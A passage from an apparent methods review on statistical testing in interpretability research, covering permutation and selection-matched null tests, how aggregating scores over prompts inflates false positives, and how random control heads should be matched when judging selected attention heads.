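| Religion and party | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Race and party | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Race and ideology | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Race and religion | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

Testing a head on new wording is a weaker check than testing it on new groups, because a head that fits the original groups by chance will probably fit them under another wording too. Testing on new groups avoids this problem, but each half then contains fewer groups, which makes the scores noisier.

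For race and religion, the score falls by more than half. No head won more than 22 of 200 random splits in that family, while the layer 11 head won 87 for religion and party. So the p-value of 0.0155 is evidence that some head tracks differences by race and religion, but there is little evidence about which one.

### Twelve pairs or 240 answers

Robbani also tested which layers affect the model's answers. While the model answered survey questions as a member of one group, Robbani replaced the outputs of all 32 heads in a layer, at the token naming the group, with those for another group. Robbani then measured whether the predicted answers moved towards the second group's real ones, compared with the same replacement in a random layer. Each family had 12 pairs of groups and 20 questions per pair, giving 240 results.

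If the choice of layer makes no difference, a result is as likely to be negative as positive. The test therefore flips signs at random and records the strongest effect among the 32 layers. Flipping each of the 240 signs separately gave a significant layer in four of the six families. But the 20 results from one pair involve the same two groups and tend to vary together, so their signs can't validly be flipped separately. When Robbani averaged the results for each pair and flipped the signs of the 12 averages, no family had a significant layer. For race and ideology, the p-value rose from 0.0005 to 0.066.

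The p-value of 0.066 corrects for a search through 32 layers. Robbani had already singled out the strongest layer, layer 11, from the correlation scores before patching layer by layer. Without correcting for that search, the same effect in the same data has a p-value of 0.002, low enough to remain significant after correction for the 12 tests at layers chosen beforehand.

### Repeating the whole search

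Taking the maximum works when a method picks the best item from a list. Many methods select in several stages that each depend on the labels, so the test has to repeat every stage. The result is a selection-matched null. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) gives a detailed example.

They gave Pythia-410M, a small language model with 384 heads, prompts containing 200 letters, each B or C, followed by 50 As and a request to choose "various" or "successful". Neither word is correct, but the model's preference between them shifts when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150. To find the heads behind the shift, Li and colleagues:

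1. rank all heads by how much their direct contribution to the preference changes with the number of Bs, and keep the top 192;
2. ablate and patch each of the 192 separately, and keep the best 48;
3. build a set one head at a time, each time adding the head that most improves the set's combined score for ablation and patching;
4. stop when ablating the set removes at least 85% of the shift and patching reproduces at least 70% of it, or when the set has 12 heads.

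There are about 10²² possible sets of 12 heads (calculated), so a search like this can find a set that appears to explain noise. If a test kept the chosen heads fixed and shuffled the labels on the data used to select them, the p-value would be far too small, because the heads were chosen to fit the real labels and not the shuffled ones. Keeping the heads fixed is valid on fresh data, because the selection could not have fit that data's noise. A test must therefore repeat every step that used the labels for each shuffle, unless it measures the result on data that none of those steps used.

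The null test uses prompts with the letters in random order. The two prompts in each pair have the same letters in the same order, except that 100 letters are C in one and B in the other. In each of 99 trials, Li and colleagues swap the labels "50" and "150" within each pair with probability one half. They then rerun the ranking, the shortlists, the greedy search and the averages used for patching, and score the resulting set on separate prompts whose labels they have also swapped.

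The score is the amount of the shift that the set accounts for, averaged over ablation and patching. It isn't a share of the shift because the shift is close to zero in shuffled data, and dividing by it would produce meaninglessly large numbers. The set found with the real labels scored 2.69. None of the 99 trials scored as high, so p = 1/100, the lowest value possible with 99 trials.

One search evaluates about 700 sets of heads, so the real search and its 99 repetitions need about 70,000 evaluations (calculated), each on many prompts. Two shortcuts reduce the computation. All interventions are at the last token, so the program can store and reuse most of the computation for earlier tokens. The output after an ablation does not depend on the labels, so the program can also reuse it whenever a later trial tests the same set. Patching results are harder to reuse because swapping labels changes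 the averages that the program patches in.

Li and colleagues apply the test only if there are at least eight different pairs. Eight pairs allow 2⁸ = 256 patterns of swaps. Swapping every pair only reverses the sign of the shift, which the score ignores, so 128 patterns are distinct and the smallest exact p-value is 1/128, or 0.008. With seven pairs it would be 1/64, or 0.016, which is too high for a test at the 1% level (both p-values are calculated).

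This requirement excludes three of the four letter orders they studied. When all the Bs come first, for example, only one possible prompt has 50 Bs and only one has 150, so running those prompts 96 times still gives a single pair.

### What a rejected null leaves open

A permutation test can be easy to pass even if it repeats the whole search. The score that Li and colleagues use cannot exceed the size of the shift, and swapping labels destroys the shift. In their main experiment, the shift was about 3.2. Randomly swapping labels within the 96 pairs would produce a shift above 0.64 in only about 5% of trials, so even a perfect search on shuffled data would have had almost no chance of reaching the actual score of 2.69. A set that accounted for only a third of the real shift would probably have passed too (all calculated).

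The rejection therefore shows that the number of Bs affects the model's preference and that the selected heads account for more of this effect than a search through noise would. It does not show that these heads are better than others. The main experiment provides better evidence on that point, since ablating the selected heads removed 87% of the shift, while ablating random heads from the same layers removed 7%.

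A shuffle can also break several connections at once, as in Aamir and Bin Adil's test. When Robbani shuffles the groups' names, the survey distances lose their connection both with what the model represents about the groups and with the similarity of the words that describe them. Groups with similar descriptions, such as neighbouring income brackets, often have similar opinions. Adjusting for word similarity reduced the layer 11 head's correlation for education and income from 0.67 to 0.35. For race and religion, the adjusted correlation was 0.23 and no longer significant (p = 0.056).

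In the two families with the strongest results, between 84% and 92% of all heads had correlations above 0.3, so a significant result for the best head also does not mean that the information is confined to a few places.

A head can also represent something that the model does not use in its answers. In the three families where Robbani patched the layer 11 head alone, the patch never moved the model's answers significantly towards the other group's real answers. For race and religion, it moved them away, and in all 12 pairs it did worse than patching a random head.

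## How does combining scores over prompts, criteria and thresholds change the pass rate?

Researchers usually score a head on many prompts, and sometimes by several criteria or with several random seeds, then use an aggregation rule to turn the results into one decision. The choice of rule can change the share of heads that pass by chance from one in a thousand to nearly all, even for the same scores.

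### One head, 56 heads or 386

Suppose a researcher measures each of the invented model's 1,024 heads on ten independent prompts. No head has any connection with the behaviour, so each effect is as likely to be positive as negative, and the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of signs are equally likely. Because the model also has 1,024 heads, the expected number of heads that pass a selection rule equals the number of patterns that satisfy the rule. One head is expected to be positive on all ten prompts, 56 on at least eight, and 386 on at least six, so a rule that requires a positive effect on a majority of prompts is expected to pass more than a third of the heads.

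A significance test on each prompt doesn't remove the problem. At the 5% level, the chance that a head is significant on at least one of ten prompts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, so "significant on any prompt" passes about 411 heads. Requiring two significant prompts lowers the count to 88, and requiring three lowers it to 12. (All counts for the invented model are calculated.)

Combining scores also magnifies small errors in the null. Removing a head tends to do some harm whatever the task, so suppose that 60% of chance effects are positive instead of 50%. Then 648 heads pass the majority rule and 171 pass the eight-of-ten rule. Increasing the number of prompts to 100 would raise the number that pass a majority rule to about 996.

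### Ten prompts that behave like two

The strict rules pass few heads by chance because the prompts are independent. If the researcher instead subtracts the same noisy baseline run from all ten measurements, the ten scores have a correlation of 0.5 with one another. A head is then positive on every prompt whenever its baseline is the smallest of eleven random numbers, which has a probability of 1/11. The expected number of heads that pass the all-ten rule therefore rises from one to 93. The table gives the expected counts for jointly normal scores.

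| Positive on | Independent prompts | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one prompt | 1,023 | 931 | 788 |
| Six or more | 386 | 465 | 487 |
| Eight or more | 56 | 279 | 383 |
| All ten | 1 | 93 | 236 |

Correlation between heads doesn't change the expected count, but it widens the range around it, as *Data Reuse and the Long Shadow of Error* (2026) explains for statistical tests in general. For the eight-of-ten rule with independent prompts, a correlation of 0.01 between the heads' pass/fail results would raise the standard deviation of the count from 7 to 24 (calculated).

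The most common source of correlated prompts is the template, a sentence frame that researchers fill with different words. A head that happens to react to the frame will react similarly to every prompt built from it. If ten prompts come from two templates and a head's sign depends only on the template, the ten results amount to two coin tosses. The same 256 heads then pass the six-of-ten, eight-of-ten and all-ten rules. Fifty more prompts from the same two templates would add no information, so each template should count as one cluster.

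Real networks respond to templates in this way. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that tested whether GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. The templates fell into two groups, with circuits sharing many connections within a group and almost none between groups.

Which prompts cluster together can depend on the model. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) used sentences that contain two names, one of them repeated, and that the model has to complete with the other name. They varied the order of the names and used 15 different wordings. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clusters, one for each order, with no clear grouping by wording. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller clusters based on wording. Fifteen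 wordings might therefore provide far more independent evidence in Pythia-160M than in GPT-2 small. However, these clusters describe real circuits, so they are only a rough guide to how chance effects would correlate.

Rerunning a method on random subsets of one dataset also produces correlated votes. *Certified Circuits* (2026) repeats the circuit search many times, deleting random examples each time, and marks each component as in, out or undecided according to how consistently the search includes it. The procedure guarantees that a certified decision would survive a limited number of changes to the dataset, but a component can be stable for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. If each rerun drops a fifth of the examples, average scores from two reruns have a correlation of about 0.8. A sign rule requiring eight votes out of ten would then pass 383 heads in the invented model (both figures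 are calculated).

### Which real heads each rule finds

Requiring a component to pass on every prompt keeps the null pass rate low, but it can exclude real components. Some matter only in certain contexts. Others have a backup, so removing them has an effect only on prompts where the backup is inactive, as with the two components described earlier that each copy the input.

We can compare the rules fairly by giving them all the same null pass rate. A union over prompts passes a head that scores above the cut-off on any prompt, which is the same as putting the cut-off on its maximum score. An intersection requires the head to score above the cut-off on every prompt, which puts the cut-off on its minimum score. In the table, each rule's cut-off lets 56 unrelated heads pass. The noise on each of ten independent prompts has a standard deviation of 1, and the percentages are the chances of finding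 each of two kinds of real head (all calculated).

| Rule | Effect of 1 on every prompt | Effect of 3 on two prompts, none on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Mean above 0.51 | 94% | 62% |
| Maximum above 2.54 (union) | 47% | 90% |
| Positive on eight or more (vote) | 80% | 14% |
| Minimum above −0.67 (intersection) | 61% | 10% |

The mean is best for finding real heads with a modest effect on every prompt, and the maximum is best for those with a strong effect on a few prompts. The intersection is so strict that it needs a negative cut-off to pass 56 unrelated heads. With a cut-off of zero, it would pass one unrelated head, but it would find only 18% of the real heads with a modest effect on every prompt and 0.4% of those with a strong effect on a few.

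Positive and negative effects cancel in the mean, a weakness the table doesn't show. Wu and colleagues make a related criticism of averaging over templates, which can make it look as if the model uses one circuit for a task when it uses several.

Some methods let the researcher choose between breadth and strength. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) looks for features, which are learned patterns of activation, that matter for a given fact. It pools a feature's scores *s* over *m* phrasings with a power mean:

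pooled score = (average of *s*^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Suppose one feature scores 1 on each of four phrasings, and another scores 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the rest. Both average 1. With ρ = 1/2, their pooled scores are 1 and 0.25, which favours the feature that recurs. With ρ = 2, they are 1 and 2, which favours the feature with a strong effect on only one phrasing (calculated). The method also discards features that move in different directions on different phrasings. If directions were random, this filter would keep half of the features with two phrasings but only about 0.2% with ten independent ones (calculated), so it protects against chance much better when there are more phrasings.

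A low threshold on the share of prompts can still be strict if components rarely meet the criterion by chance on a single prompt. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), a head counts as a retrieval head if it retrieves the correct answer on more than 10% of prompts. Suppose there are 100 independent prompts and 1,024 heads. If unrelated heads retrieve the correct answer by accident on 5% of prompts, about 12 heads will pass. If that rate is 10%, about 427 will pass, and if it is 15%, about 922 will (calculated). Accidental retrieval is presumably rare because there are many possible answers, but its rate has to be measured to know whether the 10% threshold is lenient.

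### Four random pairings of prompts

Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, shows how much a selection can depend on an arbitrary choice of prompts. Mazaheri used activation patching on Qwen3.6-27B in a task that requires the model to track objects as they change places. Each target prompt received an activation from another prompt, the donor, and Mazaheri measured how much easier this made it to read the donor's value from the model's later activations. A random seed paired donors with targets.

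Mazaheri tested 42 components, including whole layers and single heads, on 140 pairs of prompts, and repeated the experiment with four random pairings. With the Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 5% within each pairing, 21, 19, 15 and 23 components were significant. Only 14 were significant in all four pairings, and 26 were significant in at least one (the second figure is calculated). A study with a single pairing would have reported between 7% and 64% more components than the 14 that were significant in all four.

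Some of the 12 unstable components may have real effects. They passed 22 times in total over the four pairings, whereas the correction should allow only about one false positive per pairing if the p-values are accurate (calculated). Ten of the 12 are single heads in layer 39 with effect magnitudes between 0.001 and 0.005, compared with 0.035 to 0.051 for that layer's whole residual stream. Head 17 in that layer had a small positive effect in every pairing but was significant in only two. A real effect that passes a test half the time would pass all four of four independent tests only one time in 16.

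Mazaheri also repeated the analysis with two other measures of readability. Thirteen components were significant in all four pairings with the first measure, and 18 were with the second. The attention block in layer 48 and head 15 in layer 39 were each significant in 11 of the 12 combinations of pairing and measure, so a rule that required all 12 would have discarded both.

Another result in the paper depends on how the heads in a layer are summarised. Mazaheri measured how much more each head attends to a passage when the task requires information from it, and compared layer 39 with three other layers. Dividing the largest value in layer 39 by the median in the other layers gave a ratio of 4.5. But this compares a maximum with a median, and when Mazaheri shuffled the heads among the layers, a random layer still had a ratio of 3.46. The ratio was 1.90 using medians for both and 1.16 using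 maximums for both. Mazaheri reports the 1.90 without a p-value, because a claim about a layer needs a sample of layers and there were only four.

### A union of two criteria

When a rule combines different criteria, a union passes at least as many components by chance as its most lenient part. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, select "safety neurons" and edit their weights so that a model refuses harmful requests in more languages. They compare each neuron's average activation on harmful and harmless requests and apply two criteria:

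1. The difference must be more than two standard deviations above the average difference in the neuron's layer.
2. Cohen's *d*, the difference divided by the neuron's own variation between requests, must exceed 1.

The main text describes neurons that meet both criteria, but the exact definition in the appendix includes neurons that meet either one. Under a null with shuffled labels, about 186 of the 8,192 neurons in a layer would meet the first criterion, which is again the mean plus two standard deviations, if the differences are normally distributed. With 100 requests of each kind, practically none would meet the second. About 186 neurons per layer would therefore pass under the appendix's definition, and practically none under the main text's (all counts are calculated).

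The second criterion protects only against sampling noise. A neuron could still pass under either version of the rule by responding to the style of the harmful prompts, as in the method of Zhao and colleagues. Liang and colleagues don't report a null test of the rule or a comparison with random neurons. Their edit reduced unsafe answers in Llama-3.2-1B from 28.3% to 17.5% on average over eight languages. Editing neurons chosen by a probe's weights instead reduced them to 14.9%, so the benefit doesn't depend on this particular union.

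### The best of 200,000 runs

Thresholds are a special case because they are nested. A head that passes at 0.1% also passes at 1% and 5%, so a union over these three thresholds passes only as many heads as the 5% threshold. A false positive becomes more likely when researchers try several thresholds and keep the one that gives the best result. If ten thresholds gave ten unrelated sets of heads, there would be a 40% chance that at least one set appeared significant at the 5% level. Nested sets overlap, so the real figure is between 5% and 40%.

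Searching over many conditions can raise the pass rate much further. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) damaged LLaVA 1.6, a model that takes pictures and text, to imitate 278 people with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke. Each person had named 175 pictures, and the researchers sorted the answers into seven categories, such as correct answers, related words and invented words. A damaged model matched a person if its counts were close enough in at least six categories.

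The researchers varied the damaged layer, the share of its units they damaged and the amount of noise they added, which gave 4,000 conditions. They ran each condition with 50 random seeds, which determined which units they damaged. For 97.8% of the patients, at least one of these 200,000 runs was a match.

Yang and colleagues give two chance rates. A single randomly chosen condition matches 13.42% of patients on average. Drawing five random conditions and counting a patient as matched if any of them fits raises the rate to 34.86%. If all patients were equally easy to match, five independent draws would match 51% of them (calculated). The actual rate is lower because some patients match many conditions and others match very few.

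Neither baseline accounts for a search through 200,000 runs. If the runs were independent, a patient whose profile matched only one run in 50,000 would have a 98% chance of matching at least one (calculated). The 97.8% match rate is therefore mainly evidence that the model can produce a wide range of error patterns. The range has limits, since four of the six unmatched patients mostly produced real words that sound like the correct word, an error the model rarely makes.

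The share of patients matched also depends on how one combines the seeds. It fell to 55.8% when Yang and colleagues took each patient's best condition and used its median number of matching categories over the 50 seeds instead of its maximum. The median better reflects what the condition typically does, but they had still chosen the condition for its best run on the same patient.

The paper's fairest comparison uses five real conditions and five artificial ones drawn from a statistical imitation of the model's errors. The real conditions matched 34.86% of patients, and the artificial ones matched 25.82%. When a match required only five categories, the real conditions had no advantage (62.65% against 63.38%). It is unclear what the first difference means, because the artificial conditions destroy the correlations between categories according to the main text but preserve them according to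 the supplement. Testing the headline result in the same way would require searching 200,000 artificial conditions for each patient.

### Calculating the null for the whole rule

A lenient rule is acceptable if its null pass rate is known. A researcher who expects context-dependent heads can accept any head that passes on at least one of ten prompts, and test each prompt at 0.5% instead of 5%. On average, at most 51 of the 1,024 unrelated heads then pass, by the Bonferroni argument, however the prompts are correlated. More elaborate ways to combine p-values can find more real effects, but some lack this guarantee. *Aggregating Dependent Signals with Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests* (2023) notes that the tests it studies, which researchers often use when the dependence is unknown, do not control false positives under every kind of dependence.

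One can also estimate the rate with a selection-matched null, which applies the whole combined rule to each shuffled dataset. If the rule compares two conditions, each shuffle should swap them for all of a template's prompts or for none. This preserves the correlations within each template and between heads, but the number of templates then limits what the study can show. With five templates, a head unrelated to the behaviour still has a 1 in 32 chance of favouring the target condition in all of them. About 32 of the 1,024 heads would pass that test by chance, however many prompts each template supplied.

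## Which random components make a fair comparison?

A permutation test cannot show that the selected heads matter more than other heads, so to support that claim researchers also need to perform the same intervention on random heads and compare the results. The usual control is a matched random set, drawn from heads that share certain properties, such as layer, with the selected ones.

### One random set

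Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, looked for heads that continue sequences such as days of the week. In Pythia 1B, removing the five selected heads lowered accuracy by 38 percentage points, compared with 3 points for five random heads from the same layers. But when Xu drew ten random sets, the average loss was 21 points and the largest was 73, more than the loss from removing the selected heads.

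How much results vary between random sets is hard to predict. *Inherited Heads* (Das, 2026) tried to steer models that listen to six speakers into describing a chosen one. In the model Ultravox, five random sets of 29 heads, matched on the number of heads in each layer, succeeded on between 1% and 65% of trials. In Qwen2-Audio, five random sets of 34 heads succeeded on between 13% and 16%. The random sets in Alam's audit of bias heads also varied widely.

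Testing on more items doesn't make up for having only one random set. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, steered 20 selected heads in a model that reads pictures and text. Over 880 test items, the average effect was 0.139 for the selected heads and 0.102 for one random set (p = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰). This is strong evidence that these two sets differ, but a second random set might have had a larger effect than the selected one. Das gives no confidence interval for the difference between a selected set and random ones because resampling the test items would leave out the largest source of variation, the choice of random heads.

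### The rank p-value

A better test draws *R* random sets and counts the number *b* that do at least as well as the selected set:

p = (*b* + 1) / (*R* + 1).

The p-value comes from a permutation test with random sets in place of shuffles, so with *R* random sets it can't be lower than 1/(*R* + 1). That minimum is 0.5 for one set, 0.048 for 20 and 0.004 for 250. In Xu's example, at least one of the ten random sets beat the selected heads, so the p-value is at least 2/11, or 0.18 (calculated).

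The limit on how small a p-value the random draws can give matters even more when a study tests several selections. With 12 selected sets and a Bonferroni correction, each set needs at least 239 random draws before it can pass at the 5% level (calculated).

Xu reports ratios, which can be unstable. In one case, removing the selected heads lowered performance by 18 points, while removing random heads lowered it by 0.5 on average. Xu describes this as a 34-fold difference, but the ratio is so large mainly because the random average is close to zero. The random sets had a standard deviation of 5.1 points, so the selected set was about 3.4 standard deviations from their average (calculated from these figures).

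### Number, layer, output and attention

The number of heads is the simplest property to match. In Ultravox, Das's top 25 heads steered the model successfully on 28% of trials, the top 50 on 69% and the top 100 on 98%.

A mismatch in size can reverse a result. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compares circuits found by different reasonable analyses of the same model and counts how often two analyses lead to different claims. Across all circuit sizes, the claims differed for 73% of pairs of real circuits and 68% of pairs of random ones, which makes the random circuits look more stable. But a random circuit with more than 1,000 connections touches all 156 components, so all such circuits lead to the same claim. With size held fixed, the claims differed for 27% of real pairs and 42% of random pairs.

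Random components should come from the same layers as the selected ones, because some layers matter for almost everything. In OLMo 1B, all five heads that Xu selected for continuing sequences were in the first layer. Removing them lowered accuracy from 80.5% to zero, but removing five random heads from that layer also lowered it by 57.5 points on average. A comparison with random heads from later layers would probably have made the selected five look far more special.

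Xu considers this a weak test of the five heads because removing any five heads from that layer is destructive. The layer also has only 11 other heads, so two random sets of five share more than two heads on average (calculated), and ten such draws give much less information than ten independent ones. Accuracy also can't fall below zero, so removing the selected heads could not have shown a larger effect.

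For a fair comparison, the random heads must come from the same layers as the heads being tested. In one set that Das tested in Ultravox, the heads were at layer 6 on average, while those in the available random sets were at layer 23 on average. Das therefore draws no conclusion about whether that set did worse than chance.

A fair comparison uses random heads whose outputs are about as large as those of the selected heads because, as with the language neurons, a large change can do damage in any component. If the intervention acts on attention, the random heads should also match the selected ones in how much they attend to the blocked input. Blocking attention to a picture does nothing to a head that never attends to it.

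### Visual heads

Kadir and Sonntag show how much the conclusion can depend on the controls. They ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B by how strongly each attends to the part of a picture that a question is about. They made 12 rankings by combining two kinds of question (which panel is third from the left, or where the truck is), two collections of pictures, and three places from which to measure attention (the last token of the prompt, the words of the question, and the words of the generated answer). From each ranking they took the top 100 heads, about 9% of the total.

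They put each set through two tests:

- Masking: the researchers stop the heads from attending to the picture while the model answers a multiple-choice question about it. The score is the fall in the probability of the right answer, minus the fall when the picture is unrelated to the question.
- Steering: the model sees four photos in a grid, and the researchers force the heads to attend to one of them. The score is the probability of the right answer when the heads attend to the right photo, minus its probability when they attend to a wrong one.

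They used three kinds of random control, none of which included any of the selected heads:

- Layer-matched sets have the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set.
- Layer- and attention-matched sets also replace each head with one from the same fifth of heads by attention to pictures.
- Any-layer sets ignore both properties. Kadir and Sonntag used these only for steering.

The table shows how many of the four selected sets in each row beat all 20 random sets.

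| Attention measured from | Masking, layer-matched | Masking, layer- and attention-matched | Steering, layer-matched | Steering, layer- and attention-matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Words of the question | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Generated answer | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The choice of control hardly affects the masking results. Random sets almost never changed the answer, so even small effects were detectable. With only 20 random sets, no result could be significant after correction for 12 selections, so Kadir and Sonntag drew 250 layer-matched sets for the two strongest selections, which used descriptive questions and attention from the question's words. These selections scored 0.116 and 0.126, while the random sets averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.007. Both scored higher than all 250 random sets, which gives p = 0.004, or 0.048 after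 correction. The other five selections that scored higher than all 20 layer-matched sets may also have real effects, but 20 sets are too few to establish that.

In the steering test, the layer-matched random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84, and the any-layer sets varied almost as much. The selected sets scored from −0.30 to 0.17, and none clearly beat its layer-matched controls. However, four selected sets beat all 20 of their controls when the controls were matched on both layer and attention. For one of the four, adding the attention match lowered the p-value from 0.24 to 0.048. Four is more than expected by chance, which would be about 0.6 of the 12 sets (calculated), but the selected sets share many heads, so the tests are not independent. Kadir and Sonntag conclude that steering is not specific to the selected heads at this strength.

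The strength of the intervention may hide the difference between selected and random heads. The standard setting adds 10,000 to a head's attention logits (its attention scores before they are converted to shares) for the chosen photo and subtracts 10,000 for the others, so the head attends to almost nothing else. In a small trial with 3 instead of 10,000, the two strongest selections from the masking test scored 0.87 and 0.79, while their random sets reached at most 0.03 and 0.35. With only five random sets for each selection, the lowest possible p-value was 0.17. As Sheng and Fu note, failing to reject a null "is not an equivalence test", so selected heads that fail to beat random sets may still be better than random.

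Sets chosen for their potential to do damage are also useful controls, alongside random heads. Kadir and Sonntag masked such sets, including three whole layers and 400 random heads. These scored at most 0.025, compared with 0.125 for the strongest selection. The 100 heads that attend most to pictures scored −0.002, so heavy attention to pictures can't explain the masking result.

### A lenient screen before a strict test

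A study can begin with a rule that is easy to pass if the later tests are strict. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied an early stage in the training of Pythia models. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone, the models at this stage give "John" a higher probability than "Mary" as the recipient. To find heads that cause this error, Dahiya and Blondin replaced each head's output and kept the head if two measures improved by any amount: the probability of the right name, and its lead over both the repeated name and an unrelated one.

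A quarter of the heads would satisfy two unrelated sign conditions by chance, as in the invented model. The actual numbers were lower:

| Model | Heads | Expected by chance if unrelated (calculated) | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official 160M | 144 | 36 | 21 |
| Retrained 160M | 144 | 36 | 12 |
| Official 410M | 384 | 96 | 17 |
| Official 1B | 128 | 32 | 22 |

The counts are low, presumably because replacing a head usually does some harm. They provide no evidence that any head causes the error. Dahiya and Blondin then ranked the heads on separate prompts, but the final sets are as large as the lists that passed the screen, so the ranking removed no heads and the selection depended only on the sign rule.

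They then fixed the sets, replaced the heads' outputs with averages from other prompts, and measured the effect on prompts with new names and new sentence templates. The preference for the right name over the repeated one increased in all four models, with confidence intervals above zero. This is evidence against luck, because heads that had passed by luck would have had no tendency to help on these new prompts.

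For the two 160M models, Dahiya and Blondin also built 200 control sets from heads in the same layers. They chose heads that resembled the selected ones in six properties:

- attention from the last token to the first mention of the repeated name;
- attention to its second mention;
- attention to the other name;
- the size of the head's output;
- how strongly the output favours the repeated name;
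- how well the information read at the first mention identifies the name there.

The table shows how much replacing each set improved the right name's lead, measured in logits.

| Model | Lead over | Selected set | 200 matched sets | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official 160M | Repeated name | 1.092 | −0.023 to 0.056 | 0.005 |
| Official 160M | Both other names | 0.410 | −0.023 to 0.054 | 0.005 |
| Retrained 160M | Repeated name | 0.319 | −0.007 to 0.316 | 0.005 |
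| Retrained 160M | Both other names | 0.240 | −0.016 to 0.250 | 0.015 |

In the official model, the selected heads are far outside the range of the random controls. In the retrained model, they beat the best control set by only 0.003 on one measure, and two control sets did at least as well as they did on the other (a count calculated from the p-value). Three rows have the same p-value of 0.005 because it depends only on how the selected heads rank against the controls, not on the size of the difference, so a study should also report the range of the controls.

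The lenient screen did not weaken the claim about the set as a whole, but it limits claims about individual heads, because some of the 21 in the official model may have passed by chance and contribute nothing.

### How much overlap to expect

Layer matching also matters when researchers compare two selections. An earlier study reported that Bunny, another model that reads pictures and text, has no heads that can be used to steer it to a chosen picture panel. To test whether that study had measured attention at the wrong moment, Das selected 100 heads by their attention at the end of the prompt and 100 by their attention during the answer. The two sets shared 72 heads, compared with 22.4 expected by chance, so the timing probably did not explain the earlier result.

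To calculate such an expectation, suppose layer *l* has *n*ₗ heads, of which the two selections contain *a*ₗ and *b*ₗ. If the choice within each layer is random, the expected overlap is

Σ *a*ₗ*b*ₗ / *n*ₗ.

In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, I calculate that two random selections of 100 heads would share 9.8 heads on average if both are spread evenly over all layers, and 19.5 if both are spread evenly over the same 16 layers. Das estimated the expected overlap by repeatedly drawing random sets with as many heads in each layer as the original selections, which also shows how much the overlap varies.

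For each of three audio models, Das compared the top 100 heads for tracking speakers with the top 100 for a written version of the task, ranked in a text-only model. The two sets shared 66, 71 and 74 heads. Random sets with the same number of heads in each layer would be expected to share between 19.5 and 24.5, while random sets drawn without regard to layer would be expected to share 10 or fewer (calculated).

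A stable selection can still be based on the wrong property. In Kadir and Sonntag's study, rankings from two halves of the data shared at least 96 of their top 100 heads on average. The rankings based on the last token were also this stable, but masking the heads they selected did no more damage than masking random ones. A head can consistently attend to a picture without that attention affecting the answer.

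In Das's results for Ultravox, steering success depended on the property used to rank attention heads. One ranking used the share of a head's total attention that went to the speaker in question, and the other used that speaker's share of the head's attention to the audio. The two lists had four of 100 heads in common. Steering succeeded on 1.7% of trials with the first list and 99.0% with the second.

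Overlap between selections doesn't explain why the heads work. In Ultravox, the 71 heads shared by the audio and text lists steered the model on 95% of trials, compared with 15% to 41% for five layer-matched sets from outside the audio list. But three random sets of 71 heads from within the audio list steered it on 84%, 93% and 98% of trials. The comparison with outside heads supports the audio list as a whole, but the random sets from within it give no reason to think that the shared heads are special.

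### Matching too closely

Matching control heads too closely, which epidemiologists call overmatching, can hide the effect of the property that makes a head relevant. If a head matters because it copies a name, a control head that copies the same name equally well should have the same effect. The selected heads would then not stand out, even though the explanation was correct.

The objection is sound, so the properties to match depend on the claim. If controls that copy equally well also produce the effect, that supports the claim that copying causes the error but counts against the claim that these particular heads cause it. In Dahiya and Blondin's retrained model, some control sets did about as well as the selected one. This could mean that other heads perform the same function or that the selection was poor, and the comparison alone isn't enough to tell which.

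Overmatching makes it harder for a selected set to outperform its controls, so it doesn't weaken the evidence when the set clearly outperforms them. In the official 160M model, the selected heads did far better than heads chosen to resemble them in attention and output. Similarly, matching on attention to pictures removed none of the masking effects that Kadir and Sonntag found. When a selected set does worse than closely matched controls but better than controls matched only on number and layer, both results are worth reporting, because the extra matched properties may explain the effect.

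Das points out that no control set can fully match the top 100 heads on the score used to select them, because those heads are by definition the 100 with the highest scores. The closest available control is the heads ranked 101 to 200, but comparing the two sets mainly tests where to put the cut-off.

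## Does a successful edit show that the right components were chosen?

Comparisons with random components often serve a larger argument, in which researchers use an edit (a change to a model's activations or weights) to establish where a behaviour resides:

1. A selection rule picks a location, such as 16 attention heads.
2. An edit at that location changes the behaviour in the intended way.
3. The behaviour therefore resides at that location.

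Step 3 does not follow from the other two. A courier can redirect a parcel at any depot on its route by relabelling it. A successful relabelling at the third depot does not show that the original address came from there. The argument also needs the premise that the same kind of edit would work less well elsewhere.

### The best edit at 16 heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested that premise on Inference-Time Intervention, the truthfulness method that selects heads by probe accuracy. They selected 16 of the 1,024 heads in Alpaca-7B and measured success on TruthfulQA, 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Their main measure multiplies truthfulness and informativeness scores, so a model can't do well by giving empty answers.

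The standard edit pushes each head's output in a fixed direction, from its average on untruthful answers towards its average on truthful ones. Wang and Veitch applied it to the selected heads and to 16 random sets of the same size. Editing the selected heads worked much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and editing the random heads often had no noticeable effect. Ranking one set against 16 others can't give a p-value below 1/17, or about 0.06 (calculated), so the reported p-value must depend on further assumptions. Even so, most researchers would take this result as good evidence that the right heads were selected.

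Wang and Veitch then searched for the best edit at each location:

1. They paired a truthful answer with an untruthful one to the same question.
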